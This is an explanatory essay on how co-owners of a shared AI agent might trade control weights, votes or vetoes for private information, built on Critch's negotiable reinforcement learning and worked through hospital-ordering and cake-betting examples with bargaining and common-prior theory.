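# Exchanging decision rights for information among co-owners of an AI system

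## Why a co-owner would give up control for information

An AI agent is a software system that makes decisions and carries them out on someone's behalf. People, companies or states that share control of one agent are its *co-owners*. Suppose two hospital groups, Northfield and Harbour, have bought an agent to order antibiotics for both. Harbour runs a laboratory whose test results show how fast a resistant infection is spreading. Those results are *private information* because they bear on the agent's decisions and Northfield does not have them. With the results, the agent would order better for both groups. Northfield could offer Harbour money for them, or part of its control over the agent.

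Economists have long studied the sale of information for money. In 2017, the AI researcher Andrew Critch posed the problem of trading control over a shared AI agent for information, and it still has no standard solution.

### What the trade is worth to each side

A numerical example shows when Northfield's offer makes sense. Suppose Northfield would want to order 10,000 courses of the drug in a mild winter and 14,000 in a bad one, and thinks the two equally likely. Harbour's results show which is coming. Harbour also runs remote clinics that wait weeks for new supplies, so in either winter it would order 4,000 more than Northfield would. The difference between the decisions they would choose if both knew the facts is their *bias*. Each group's *weight* is how much the agent's objective counts its interests relative to the other's, and both weights start at 0.5. Assume that the harm from a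 wrong order grows with the square of the error, as in the example of a head office and a better-informed subsidiary in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025).

θ is Northfield's ideal order, *b* is the bias and *w* is Northfield's weight. The agent picks the order *x* that minimizes *w*(*x* − θ)² + (1 − *w*)(*x* − θ − *b*)², which is *x* = θ + (1 − *w*)*b*. If the agent doesn't know θ, it uses the average value of θ, 12,000. The table gives the average harm in squared thousands of courses.

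| Arrangement | Order in a mild / bad winter | Harm to Northfield | Harm to Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no results | 14,000 / 14,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Equal weights, results given free | 12,000 / 16,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Results given, Northfield's weight cut to 0.3 | 12,800 / 16,800 | 7.84 | 1.44 |
| Harbour decides alone | 14,000 / 18,000 | 16 | 0 |

Northfield can let its weight fall to 0.3 and still be slightly better off than when it started. Below about 0.29, it would be better off without the information.

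Harbour gains even if it gives the results away, but Northfield may still need to offer something in return. Disclosure can have drawbacks that the agent's orders do not reflect, such as exposing patients' records or revealing a commercial secret to a rival. Harbour may also hold out for a larger share of the gain. However, the two groups' harms add up to 9.28 when Northfield gives up weight in exchange for the results, compared with 8 when Harbour gives them freely, because the change in weight moves the order away from the best compromise. A payment in money would not change the order.

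### Critch's information-trade problem

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two players, Alice and Bob, who build one machine to act for both. He assumed they would want a *Pareto-optimal policy*, meaning that no other policy is better for one player without being worse for the other, with each player judging by their own beliefs. If the hospitals' agent could use a cheaper warehouse that suits both groups equally well, a policy of ignoring that warehouse would not be Pareto-optimal. This is a low standard, since a policy that serves Alice and disregards Bob entirely can meet it.

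Critch's mathematical results assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and that, having taken them into account, neither wishes to change their mind. He called this assumption critical, but wrote that it is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has made observations that she has not. She would then regard Bob's beliefs as evidence, and might "concede some control over the machine" by accepting a lower weight in return for what he knows. Ignoring the difference would be risky for her, because a Pareto-optimal agent shifts weight over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes. An uninformed Alice would in effect be betting her influence against someone who has observed more than she has.

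Critch suggested one possible procedure, in which each player states their final belief as a function of the other's. A fixed-point theorem then gives a stable pair of beliefs, meaning that neither player would change their belief given the other's. Suppose Alice starts out 20% confident of a bad winter and Bob 80%, and each is willing to go halfway from their starting figure to the other's final one. The stable pair is 40% for Alice, which is halfway between 20 and 60, and 60% for Bob, which is halfway between 80 and 40.

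He himself worried that there may be several fixed points. If Alice and Bob each adopt the other's figure, then 10% for both is stable, and so is 90% for both. The method gives no reason to choose one over the other, yet the agent would order very different amounts in each case.

The method also leaves open how much weight Alice should give up for the change in her beliefs, and it relies on the owners reporting their functions honestly. If Bob falsely declares that nothing would move him from 80%, Alice ends at 50% instead of 40%. Critch ranked six open issues by estimated difficulty, with information trade third and honest reporting fifth, but solving the third seems to require solving much of the fifth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Critch then worked, wrote in its plain-language summary, *New paper*, that it was "not clear how one should carry out such trades in practice".

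Critch wanted shared ownership to work because he expected that two nations unable to agree on the policy of a joint system would each build their own. They would then race, leaving each less time to make sure that its system is safe. Even slow or complicated bargaining would push them toward separate systems. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell added less dramatic cases: office software that a team controls together, household robots that answer to a whole family, and a security system that several companies or nations share.

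The argument is weaker for a party that expects to win the race and thinks safety will be easy. In its summary, MIRI acknowledged that developers disagree widely about how hard it is to make such systems safe, and presented formal bargaining methods as a way to give them a clearer reason to cooperate.

### Two forms of exchange

Northfield can offer a *decision right*, a recognised power to determine part of what the agent does. This can be a weight, a vote, a veto or authority over one kind of decision. Harbour might receive a veto over any change of supplier. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defines such rights as authority over actions that no enforceable contract settles. It also borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to carry out one's preferred choice, and real authority, the capacity to do so. Northfield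 may keep the formal right to overrule an antibiotic order but have no basis for using it, because only Harbour knows what to expect this winter.

The exchange can take two forms. In *disclosure for weight*, Harbour shares its results and Northfield accepts a smaller weight. In *delegation*, Northfield lets Harbour set the antibiotic order without sharing its results.

When the bias is 4,000 courses, Northfield should refuse to delegate, because delegating would double its harm from 8 to 16. If Harbour wanted only 2,000 extra courses, Northfield should accept, because delegating would reduce its harm from 5 under the present terms to 4.

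Delegation is attractive because Northfield need not believe anything Harbour tells it. In *Selling authority*, Lim (2012) modelled an informed party that offers to buy the right to decide from an uninformed one. He found that, however far apart their preferences were, there were equilibria (outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour) where authority always changed hands and no information passed between them. Delegation protects Harbour's data better than its conclusions, though, because the decision may reveal what Harbour concluded. Once Northfield sees an order for 18,000 courses, it can work out that Harbour expects a bad winter.

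### Honesty, shared beliefs and the option of refusing

Harbour's director could announce at a meeting that a bad winter is coming without showing any test results. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements like this, which take no effort to make and which nobody can check. Cheap talk can fail even when both sides would gain from the truth. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of an investor and an entrepreneur who each hold information about a possible business but are too unsure to invest alone. If they could share what they know credibly, they might confirm that the business would be profitable for both. To be credible, they may need *costly signals*, which are actions too burdensome for a pretender to imitate.

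A procedure has *incentive compatibility* if each party does best by reporting truthfully. Suppose the agent relies on Harbour's forecast for the coming winter, which will in fact be mild, so Harbour's ideal order is 14,000. At equal weights, a true report produces an order of 12,000 and a false one 16,000. Both miss Harbour's ideal by 2,000, so Harbour loses nothing by lying, and with a slightly larger bias it would gain. If Northfield's weight is cut to 0.3 whatever Harbour reports, a true report misses by 1,200 and a false one by 2,800. In this small case, giving Harbour more control also gives it a reason to be honest. That could change if a more alarming report gave Harbour more weight over later orders too, since Harbour might then accept one bad order to gain influence afterwards.

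Even a true report helps only as far as the parties agree on what it means. Under a *common prior*, people with the same information would hold the same beliefs, so the two groups' epidemiologists would make the same forecast from the same test results. Much of economic theory assumes a common prior, but Critch does not think this describes people. In an interview with AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, he argued that people differ in their genes and culture, and that their priors formed before they had met many others. If he is right, Northfield could give up decision rights for Harbour's results, interpret them differently than Harbour does, and find them less valuable than it expected.

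Either side can also refuse the trade. A party's *fallback*, which negotiators call its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), is what it gets if no agreement is reached. Northfield's may be the present equal weights without the results, or an agent of its own. Under the *participation constraint*, each party must expect to do at least as well in the trade as with its fallback, so Northfield will not accept a weight below about 0.29. Since a better fallback justifies a better deal, a party has reason to overstate it. In Critch's example, Alice exaggerates her alternative so that Bob will concede her a higher weight.

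The last distinction is between private and interdependent values for the agent as a whole. Owners have *private values* if each knows what the agent is worth to itself, regardless of what the others know. For example, Northfield might be sure that the agent saves it two million dollars a year in staff time, and no laboratory result would change that figure. Owners have *interdependent values* if one owner's information changes what the agent is worth to the others. If Harbour has found that the agent's forecasts fail against the resistant strain, the agent is worth less to Northfield too, so Northfield should be suspicious if Harbour offers to sell its share.

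### What three bodies of theory contribute

Information design is the study of who should learn what, and in how much detail. A person deciding alone cannot lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. Among several parties, disclosure also changes what the others do. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents trade goods and varied what each knew about the other's valuations. Giving the agents exact values instead of only a ranking lowered the gains from trade from 98% to 91% of the maximum for pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents, but raised them from 72% to 86% for pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents. Full disclosure is therefore not a safe general rule. In the case of Northfield and Harbour, the agent needs to know which winter is coming, but may not need the patient records behind the forecast.

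Mechanism design is the study of rules under which people with private information do best by being honest. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) compares it with information design, using the case of a seller and its buyers. In mechanism design, the seller takes the buyers' knowledge as given and chooses what to offer at what price. In information design, the rule of sale is given, and the seller chooses how much the buyers learn about what the goods are worth to them. The analysis relies on payments in money, which do not change the goods. Weight in a decision is more awkward to exchange for information, because transferring it changes the decision that the information was meant to improve.

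The theory of partnership dissolution studies which owner should take control when joint owners separate, and what that owner should pay the other. In one familiar procedure, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. The theory is relevant here because a partner who is bought out gives up all control, and because private information can block a sale that would benefit both sides, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 for a single owner facing a single buyer.

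### Work since 2018

Critch, with Russell, listed his problem as future work, suggesting that the parties might share information "in exchange for adjustments to the weights". In a 2018 follow-up, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built and tested a simple agent of the kind Critch had described, but they kept the assumption of common knowledge and did not address information trade. No later paper appears to have studied the problem directly.

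More has been written on related questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Collaborative game specification* deals with bargainers who hold different private models of their situation and try to agree on a common one by cheap talk. Each has reason to misreport, and the proposed remedy is to walk away from a counterpart whose report differs too much from one's own. That would be a poor rule for Northfield, since a surprising report is what it hopes to get in exchange for control. The group's later *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes the specification of a jointly trained successor AI among the things AI systems might bargain over.

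*Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) comes closer on one point, because in its model of voting on proof-of-stake blockchains, representatives who put effort into becoming informed receive more voting weight. But they work only for pay and have no interest of their own in the outcome, whereas Harbour cares a great deal about the order.

In the economics of organisations, parties usually pay for information or decision rights with money. In Foerster and Habermacher's model, an informed subsidiary can charge head office for advice or pay head office for the right to decide. In Lim's (2014) *Communication in bargaining over decision rights*, the uninformed party names the price of control, and some informed parties turn it down, so their knowledge is wasted. If the two parties can talk first, an equilibrium without this waste exists.

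*Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) models a manager who deals repeatedly with a better-informed subordinate and rewards the subordinate with control itself. *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (Kellogg Insight, 2017) explains that the manager promises more autonomy later in return for good recommendations now, and that the subordinate eventually has either full discretion or none. Of these models, this one is the closest to Critch's trade, although the manager starts with all the formal authority and a co-owner does not.

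### The questions a designer must answer

A designer arranging the trade between Northfield and Harbour would have to settle the following questions in order, because each answer limits the next.

1. What exactly can Northfield give up: weight, votes, a veto or authority over some decisions, and for how long?
2. How much are Harbour's results worth to each side, given that Northfield must judge them before seeing them?
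3. Should Harbour disclose the results, or take over the decision and keep them?
4. What would make Harbour report honestly when its reward is influence over the very decision it is reporting on?
5. Who moves first, when Northfield cannot unlearn the results and Harbour may be slow to return a weight?
6. If no way of sharing control satisfies both, which of them should buy the other out, and at what price?

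## Specifying the control that can be given up

Before Northfield can offer Harbour more control over the agent, the two groups have to agree on what that control consists of. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of its users' interests, from among the actions that a set of fixed rules permits. A user's control can come from their weight in that sum or from a rule, such as one that gives them a veto or sole authority over some kind of decision. The agent has to follow the rules however large any user's weight is.

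### Forms of control compared

The owners could trade weights, votes, vetoes, authority over one domain, or rights over retraining and shutdown. Retraining means changing how the agent behaves by training its underlying model further.

| Form of control | Divisible? | Measurable? | Transferable? | Revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Into any fraction | Yes, once the owners fix a scale for their interests | By changing one number | By changing it back, if whoever can edit the agent cooperates |
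| Votes | Into shares, but influence moves in jumps | Poorly | By reassigning votes | By a new vote, or on an agreed expiry date |
| Veto | By subject and period, but not by degree | Only if the owners know what follows a block | By adding an owner whose approval the agent needs | With the holder's consent, or on an expiry date |
| Authority over one domain | By type of decision | By comparing the decisions each owner would make | By changing whose instructions the agent follows | For future decisions only |
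| Retraining and shutdown | By requiring joint approval | Hardly, since much of the value lies in the threat | By sharing access | Not fully, if the holder has copied the model |

An owner's influence is not proportional to its number of votes. Suppose a chain of clinics joins as a third owner with 2 votes, while Northfield and Harbour have 49 each. Any two owners make a majority, so the clinics' 2 votes count for as much as Northfield's 49. If Northfield then gives Harbour 2 of its votes, Harbour has 51 and can decide everything alone. If there are only two owners and they have equal votes, they deadlock whenever they disagree. *MPAC* (2026), which sets out a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, allows three ways to resolve a dispute: the owners reach agreement, they apply a policy they settled in advance, or they go to an arbiter they all accept.

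The value of a veto depends on what the agent does after an owner uses it. If the agent repeats last month's order, Harbour risks little by blocking a new one. If the agent orders nothing, both groups will rarely dare to block an order. A veto that covers changes to the owners' agreement is hard to take back, because its holder can block the proposal to remove it. Northfield would do better to grant a veto that expires on a fixed date.

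Authority over one kind of decision is easier to value. Northfield knows letting Harbour set the antibiotic order would double its harm, so it can decide what it would want in return. But domains overlap. If antibiotics and surgical supplies share a budget, Harbour's large antibiotic orders leave less money for the supplies Northfield still controls.

The owners should settle who controls retraining and shutdown before anything else, because an owner who can retrain the agent alone can undo every other arrangement. They could require both owners to approve retraining. For shutdown, that rule would let one owner keep a faulty agent running against the other's wishes. But if either owner can shut the agent down alone, each can threaten to do so whenever they dislike the agent's decisions.

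Weights are the best form of control to trade, since the owners can shift them by small amounts and state exactly how much they have transferred. Critch also had weights in mind.

### Fixed weights for owners who agree on the facts

The standard argument for weights comes from the economist John Harsanyi. It uses *utility*, a number for how much someone values an outcome, and *expected utility*, the average of those numbers when each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group and the group as a whole choose by expected utility, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) recounts, Harsanyi showed in 1955 that the group must then be utilitarian, meaning here that its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The hospital agent's objective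 has this form, with harm as negative utility.

Critch told AXRP host Filan that he had expected to find more ways of combining people's preferences, but many methods that had seemed different turned out to be weighted sums. He also pointed out that Harsanyi's theorem depends on the easily missed assumption that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts.

The owners must also fix the units in which they state their interests. If Harbour doubles all its utilities, its own choices stay the same, but the agent, with both weights still at 0.5, would act as if Northfield's weight had fallen to one third. An agreement on weights therefore has to include the utility functions the weights apply to.

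### Shifting weights for owners who disagree

Critch and Russell show what goes wrong with fixed weights using an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

Half the cake is worth 20 to Alice or Bob, and the whole cake is worth 30. Instead of splitting it equally, they could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this bet to the equal split.

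No fixed weights can produce this result. The colour does not affect what the cake is worth to anyone, so a robot with fixed weights has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. If Alice's weight is *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it equally scores 20. The robot therefore gives Bob the whole cake when *r* is below 1/3, splits it when *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake when *r* is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice could then expect at most 20, the value of half the cake. Likewise, Bob could expect at most 20 when *r* is exactly 2/3.

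Critch and Russell's theorem describes how the weights have to move. A Pareto-optimal agent multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that this owner's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, taking the agent's own actions as given. It also uses each owner's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that owner. At every step it picks the action that maximizes

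*w*₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is a probability under Alice's beliefs, E₁[U₁] is the utility she expects from the action given what the agent has seen, and P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the corresponding quantities for Bob.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is green. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Giving Bob the whole cake now scores 27, an equal split scores 20, and giving Alice the whole cake scores 3. The robot gives the cake to Bob, as the bet requires.

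#### How the proof works

The proof represents each possible policy as a point whose coordinates are the utility Alice expects from it under her beliefs and the utility Bob expects under his. The agent can choose at random between any two policies before it starts, so it can also reach every point on the straight line between them, and the points form a convex shape. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ for which the policy maximizes *w*₁E₁[U₁] + *w*₂E₂[U₂].

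Next, suppose someone tosses a biased coin before the agent starts, and the agent never sees the result. With probability *w*₁, the world works as Alice believes and the agent's task is to serve Alice. With probability *w*₂, the world works as Bob believes and the task is to serve Bob. The agent's expected score in this mixture of the two owners' decision problems equals the weighted sum above, so the best policies for the mixture are the Pareto-optimal policies for the real agent.

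An agent facing the mixture would use its observations to estimate which way the coin had landed. It would multiply each starting probability by how likely the observations were in that version of the world, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. These revised probabilities are the shifting weights. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which Alice and Bob hold the same beliefs, because the agent then multiplies both weights by the same number and their ratio never changes.

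#### What this means for a traded weight

Weights can change quickly. Suppose that each week, Harbour gives the actual number of admissions twice the probability that Northfield does. After five weeks, the ratio between their weights would have changed by a factor of 32. Northfield's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.03, or from 0.3 to about 0.01 if it had already traded some away. An owner who had called an event impossible would permanently lose all its weight if the event happened.

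Northfield therefore hands over part of its starting weight, and its later influence also depends on how well it predicts. Disclosure makes the rest of its weight safer, because once both groups have seen the same results, their predictions should be closer and the weights should move less. Harbour gives up bets it would probably have won.

A change in weight can also have no effect or a very large one. The cake is divided the same way whenever Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, but just above 2/3 she gets all of it. The antibiotic order moves smoothly with the weights because the agent can order any quantity. When outcomes are discrete, Critch suggests adjusting the owners' utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the shape becomes curved and each pair of weights determines a single outcome.

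### From a simulated grid to language models

In 2018, Desai and colleagues tested such an agent in FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal. Their version had two goals. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so each move had a 0.2 probability of failing and leaving the agent on a different neighbouring square.

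In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned and went to goal 1. The second owner gave eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first owner's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. On slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

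An owner who expects little more from the agent may be tempted to end the cooperation, so Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing owner's expected reward along the path. They ran 100 simulations at each point, based on that owner's beliefs. In the first run, the expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. If either hospital group could shut the agent down alone, it would be most likely to do so then. The experiment did not test whether real owners would keep to the agreement. Critch and Russell's theorem does not cover this either, and they left to future work the case where owners still control the agent after its creation.

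The FrozenLake agent had explicit weights that its programmers could set. Many newer agents run on language models. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual training methods reduce people's preferences to a single reward, which doesn't represent each user's interests separately. They tested 26 models on tasks with several users. In one task, the agent received requests from people of different rank and had to put the higher-ranking person first. For example, a chief executive might want to halt a project that an engineer wanted to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when the users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%.

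In another task, the agent had to keep confidential information from unauthorized users, some of whom tried to trick it. This matters to an owner like Harbour, which might let the agent use Harbour's results on condition that Northfield never sees them. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to the information. The study did not include the GPT-6 models, which may do better.

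The study did not test the kind of weight that Northfield would be trading. The researchers set the priorities themselves, using strict precedence by rank, a list of authorized users, or equal weights. They left more general weights to future work, so it is unclear whether a language model told to count Northfield's interests at 0.3 and Harbour's at 0.7 would do so consistently.

Vetoes and domain authority have a practical advantage over weights because a separate program can block any action that breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues favour such outside checks but warn that filtering requests may not be enough. To check a weight, the owners would have to compare the agent's orders with those each group would ideally have wanted.

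### Whether a bet on beliefs is a real gain

Critch does not recommend building agents this way. He told Filan that his result is descriptive and that he expects many bad outcomes from the process it describes. People could sign up because the terms look excellent given their beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would then repeatedly lose influence. He studies such agents because, if the parties leave gains unclaimed, one of them may find the plan worse than its fallback and walk away needlessly. He would add a fairness requirement, but he did not have a formula for it.

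One possible requirement is a minimum weight for each owner. If neither Alice's nor Bob's weight could fall below 0.35, giving the whole cake to the winner of the bet would score at most 0.65 × 30 = 19.5, so the robot would always choose the equal split, which scores 20. The minimum protects whoever is wrong about the colour, but before seeing the cake, each of them expects to be 7 worse off with it than without it.

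In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) questioned whether such bets are gains at all. He called agreement *spurious unanimity* when people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring enough trade to end it. The others want it to survive and expect only a little more traffic. Mongin argued that an international organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge, because the people's reasons conflict. Alice and Bob similarly agree to the bet for conflicting reasons, since she expects a red cake and he expects a green one.

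A defender of shifting weights could reply that Mongin was writing about an outside observer who judges what is best for a society. Alice and Bob are setting terms for their own robot, and they may bind themselves to a bet. Mongin distinguished between respecting what people have decided and treating their preferences as proof that something is good. His objection is stronger against a designer or regulator who says the bet makes both owners better off.

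Disagreement about facts also makes it harder to have the agent behave like a single rational person. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes earlier proofs, by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin, that a group whose members hold different beliefs ends up with a form of dictatorship if it both respects every unanimous preference and maximizes expected utility using one set of beliefs. In Mongin's version, the group takes either its beliefs or its goals from a single member.

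Critch and Russell's agent avoids dictatorship because it doesn't keep beliefs and goals separate. In the imaginary coin problem, a green cake is evidence both that Bob understands the world and that the agent should serve Bob. Critch acknowledged that the coin is a fiction and that many people regard mixing facts and values this way as an error.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) separate bets from other trades. They argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs deserves less respect. A trade passes their test if everyone prefers it by their own beliefs and there is also some single belief under which everyone would prefer it. Suppose an inventor is 90% sure that a new company will succeed, and an investor who is only 30% sure puts up the money in return for half the profit. This trade passes, because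 both would still accept if both were 90% sure. A wager on the price of oil fails if the two people betting differ only in their forecasts.

The cake bet fails too. If Alice and Bob shared one probability that the cake would be red, Alice would prefer the bet to an equal split only if that probability were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. The bet also reduces their total utility from 40, when each gets half, to 30, when one person gets the whole cake.

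Northfield's trade with Harbour passes the test. Before anyone sees the laboratory results, both groups think the two winters are equally likely, and on that belief both expect less harm if Harbour discloses the results and Northfield's weight falls to 0.3. The gain comes from a better order and does not depend on either side being wrong. A designer who accepts the objection to betting could therefore keep the weights fixed except when the owners agree to exchange them for information. However, owners who are confident in their own forecasts would then find the shared agent less attractive and might prefer to build their own agents.

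The test is less clear when people cannot put an exact probability on an event. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may then be too narrow. Sharing a range of probabilities does not guarantee real agreement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of two politicians who accept the same set of possible beliefs but whose agreement is spurious.

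### Common priors and what an offer reveals

When people disagree only because they have seen different evidence, combining their opinions can give a worse answer than combining the evidence. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even.

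Someone who has drawn a white ball will assume the other person probably drew a black one, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two, which is even. An agent that averaged their opinions would get this wrong. If the two people heard each other's answers, they could work this out and would both change their minds.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must have the same current beliefs if they started from a common prior and their current beliefs are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's belief, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. If co-owners met these conditions, the weights in a Pareto-optimal agent would stay fixed.

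Critch doubts that people meet either condition. He told Filan that when a disagreement seems to persist, further conversation always reveals some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information, so the two sides had not known what they disagreed about. Gilboa and colleagues cite the large volume of trade in financial markets as evidence that people's beliefs do differ.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. If risk-averse traders begin with an allocation that is Pareto-optimal given their prior beliefs, and then receive private information, they can never agree to a further exchange. If one of them wants to trade, the others should ask what that trader has learned. The result requires common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone finds it acceptable. If Harbour suddenly proposed shifting weight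 towards whichever group better predicted this winter's admissions, Northfield should suspect that Harbour's laboratory had already found something.

This result does not rule out trading disclosure for weight, because the laboratory results let the agent make orders it could not have made without them. But an offer to disclose can itself reveal what Harbour knows. The order the agent makes without the results is exactly what Harbour wants in a mild winter, but too small in a bad one. If Harbour already knows which winter is coming, and expects the order to stay the same if it keeps quiet, it will offer its results only when the winter will be bad. Northfield could then learn from the offer alone that the winter will be bad, without giving up any weight. The two groups can avoid this problem by agreeing on terms before Harbour runs its tests.

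## Working out what the information is worth

If Northfield and Harbour settle their terms before Harbour runs its tests, they have to price results that neither of them has seen. For one person deciding alone, the *value of information* is the average payoff from choosing after seeing the information, minus the payoff from the best choice without it. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018), in *The Design and Price of Information*, write this as

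value = E[u(s)] − u₀

Here u₀ is the payoff the person expects from acting on their present beliefs, and u(s) is the payoff they expect after receiving message *s* and using it to choose. E[ ] averages over the messages that might arrive. The value is zero if every message would lead to the same choice.

Information has a separate value for each owner of a shared agent, because the agent serves a weighted mixture of their interests. The three amounts to work out are therefore the gain to all the owners together, the most the buyer would concede, and the least the holder would accept.

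In the hospital example, the results cut the two groups' total harm from 16 to 8 at equal weights, so the joint gain is 8. Northfield would accept a weight as low as about 0.29 in exchange for the results. If disclosure does Harbour no harm, Harbour would disclose even if Northfield's weight rose to 0.71. But if disclosure exposes a commercial secret, and Harbour counts this as 5 units of harm, Harbour will disclose only if Northfield's weight falls to 0.43 or less. The two groups then have to settle between 0.29 and 0.43.

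If the secret is worth more than about 6.6 units to Harbour, no weight satisfies both groups, although the joint gain at equal weights is 8. Moving the weight far enough to compensate Harbour spoils too much of the order. If the groups could put a money value on harm, a payment would satisfy both for any secret worth less than 8.

### A worked example in which disclosure creates value

Alice and Bob own an agent that must pick one of two projects, each equally likely to be the right one. The right project yields 100 and the wrong one yields 0, and the owners divide the output in proportion to their weights. If their weights are equal and the agent chooses at random, each owner expects 25.

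Bob finds out which project is right. If he tells the agent, the output is 100 for certain. Alice is then better off if her weight is above 0.25, and Bob is better off if it is below 0.75. The joint gain is 50. Weight works like money here, because it divides the output without affecting which project the agent picks.

Alice should concede less if Bob's evidence is unreliable or if she already has a good idea of the answer. The table assumes that both owners start with the same beliefs.

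| Situation | Expected output without / with Bob's evidence | Lowest weight Alice should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Projects equally likely, Bob certain | 50 / 100 | 0.25 |
| Projects equally likely, Bob's evidence right 80% of the time | 50 / 80 | 0.31 |
| One project already 70% likely, Bob certain | 70 / 100 | 0.35 |
| One project already 70% likely, Bob's evidence right 60% of the time | 70 / 70 | 0.50 |

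In the last row, Bob's evidence is better than a coin toss but worth nothing, because the agent should pick the favourite even if the evidence points to the less likely project.

### A worked example in which disclosure destroys a bet

The cake from the previous section gives the opposite result. Alice and Bob are about to agree to their bet on its colour, with the winner getting the whole cake. Bob has secretly looked and knows the cake is green. If he keeps quiet, he gets the whole cake, which is worth 30 to him. If he tells Alice before they agree to the bet, they no longer disagree about the colour, so they split the cake and his share is worth 20 to him.

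Disclosure would raise Alice and Bob's joint utility from 30 to 40, but Alice won't give Bob extra weight in exchange for his information, because she still expects 27 from the bet and only 20 from a split. Bob has no reason to offer the information either, and extra weight can't persuade him, since he can't get more than the whole cake.

Matters change if Alice suspects that he has looked. Suppose she gives this a probability *p*, and assumes that if he has looked, he will take the bet only if the cake is green. His willingness to bet is then evidence of green, and her probability of red falls from 0.9 to

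0.9(1 − *p*) / [0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1]

If *p* is 0.5, she should be 82% sure of red, and the bet is worth 24.5 to her. Once *p* passes about 0.78, her probability of red is below 2/3 and she should insist on a split. If she is certain that he has looked, he has no bet to win, and his secret is worth nothing to either of them.

This is the logic of the no-trade theorems, which assume that people with the same information would agree. Without that assumption, disclosure can even lead people to bet against each other. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example of two traders who each hold 5 units of a good in all three possible states. They hear the same imprecise public news, interpret it differently, and then both prefer a trade that gives one of them 5.30 units in one state and 4.81 in each of the others.

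Money would make Bob's secret less wasteful. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each of them. They could split every cake and bet $15 on the colour. Each would expect 20 + 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15 = 32, which is better than the 27 from betting the cake itself. Bob would still gain by keeping quiet until Alice had agreed, but she would lose only the $15 that he gained, and the cake would still be worth 40 to them in total.

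### The influence that a better forecaster gives up

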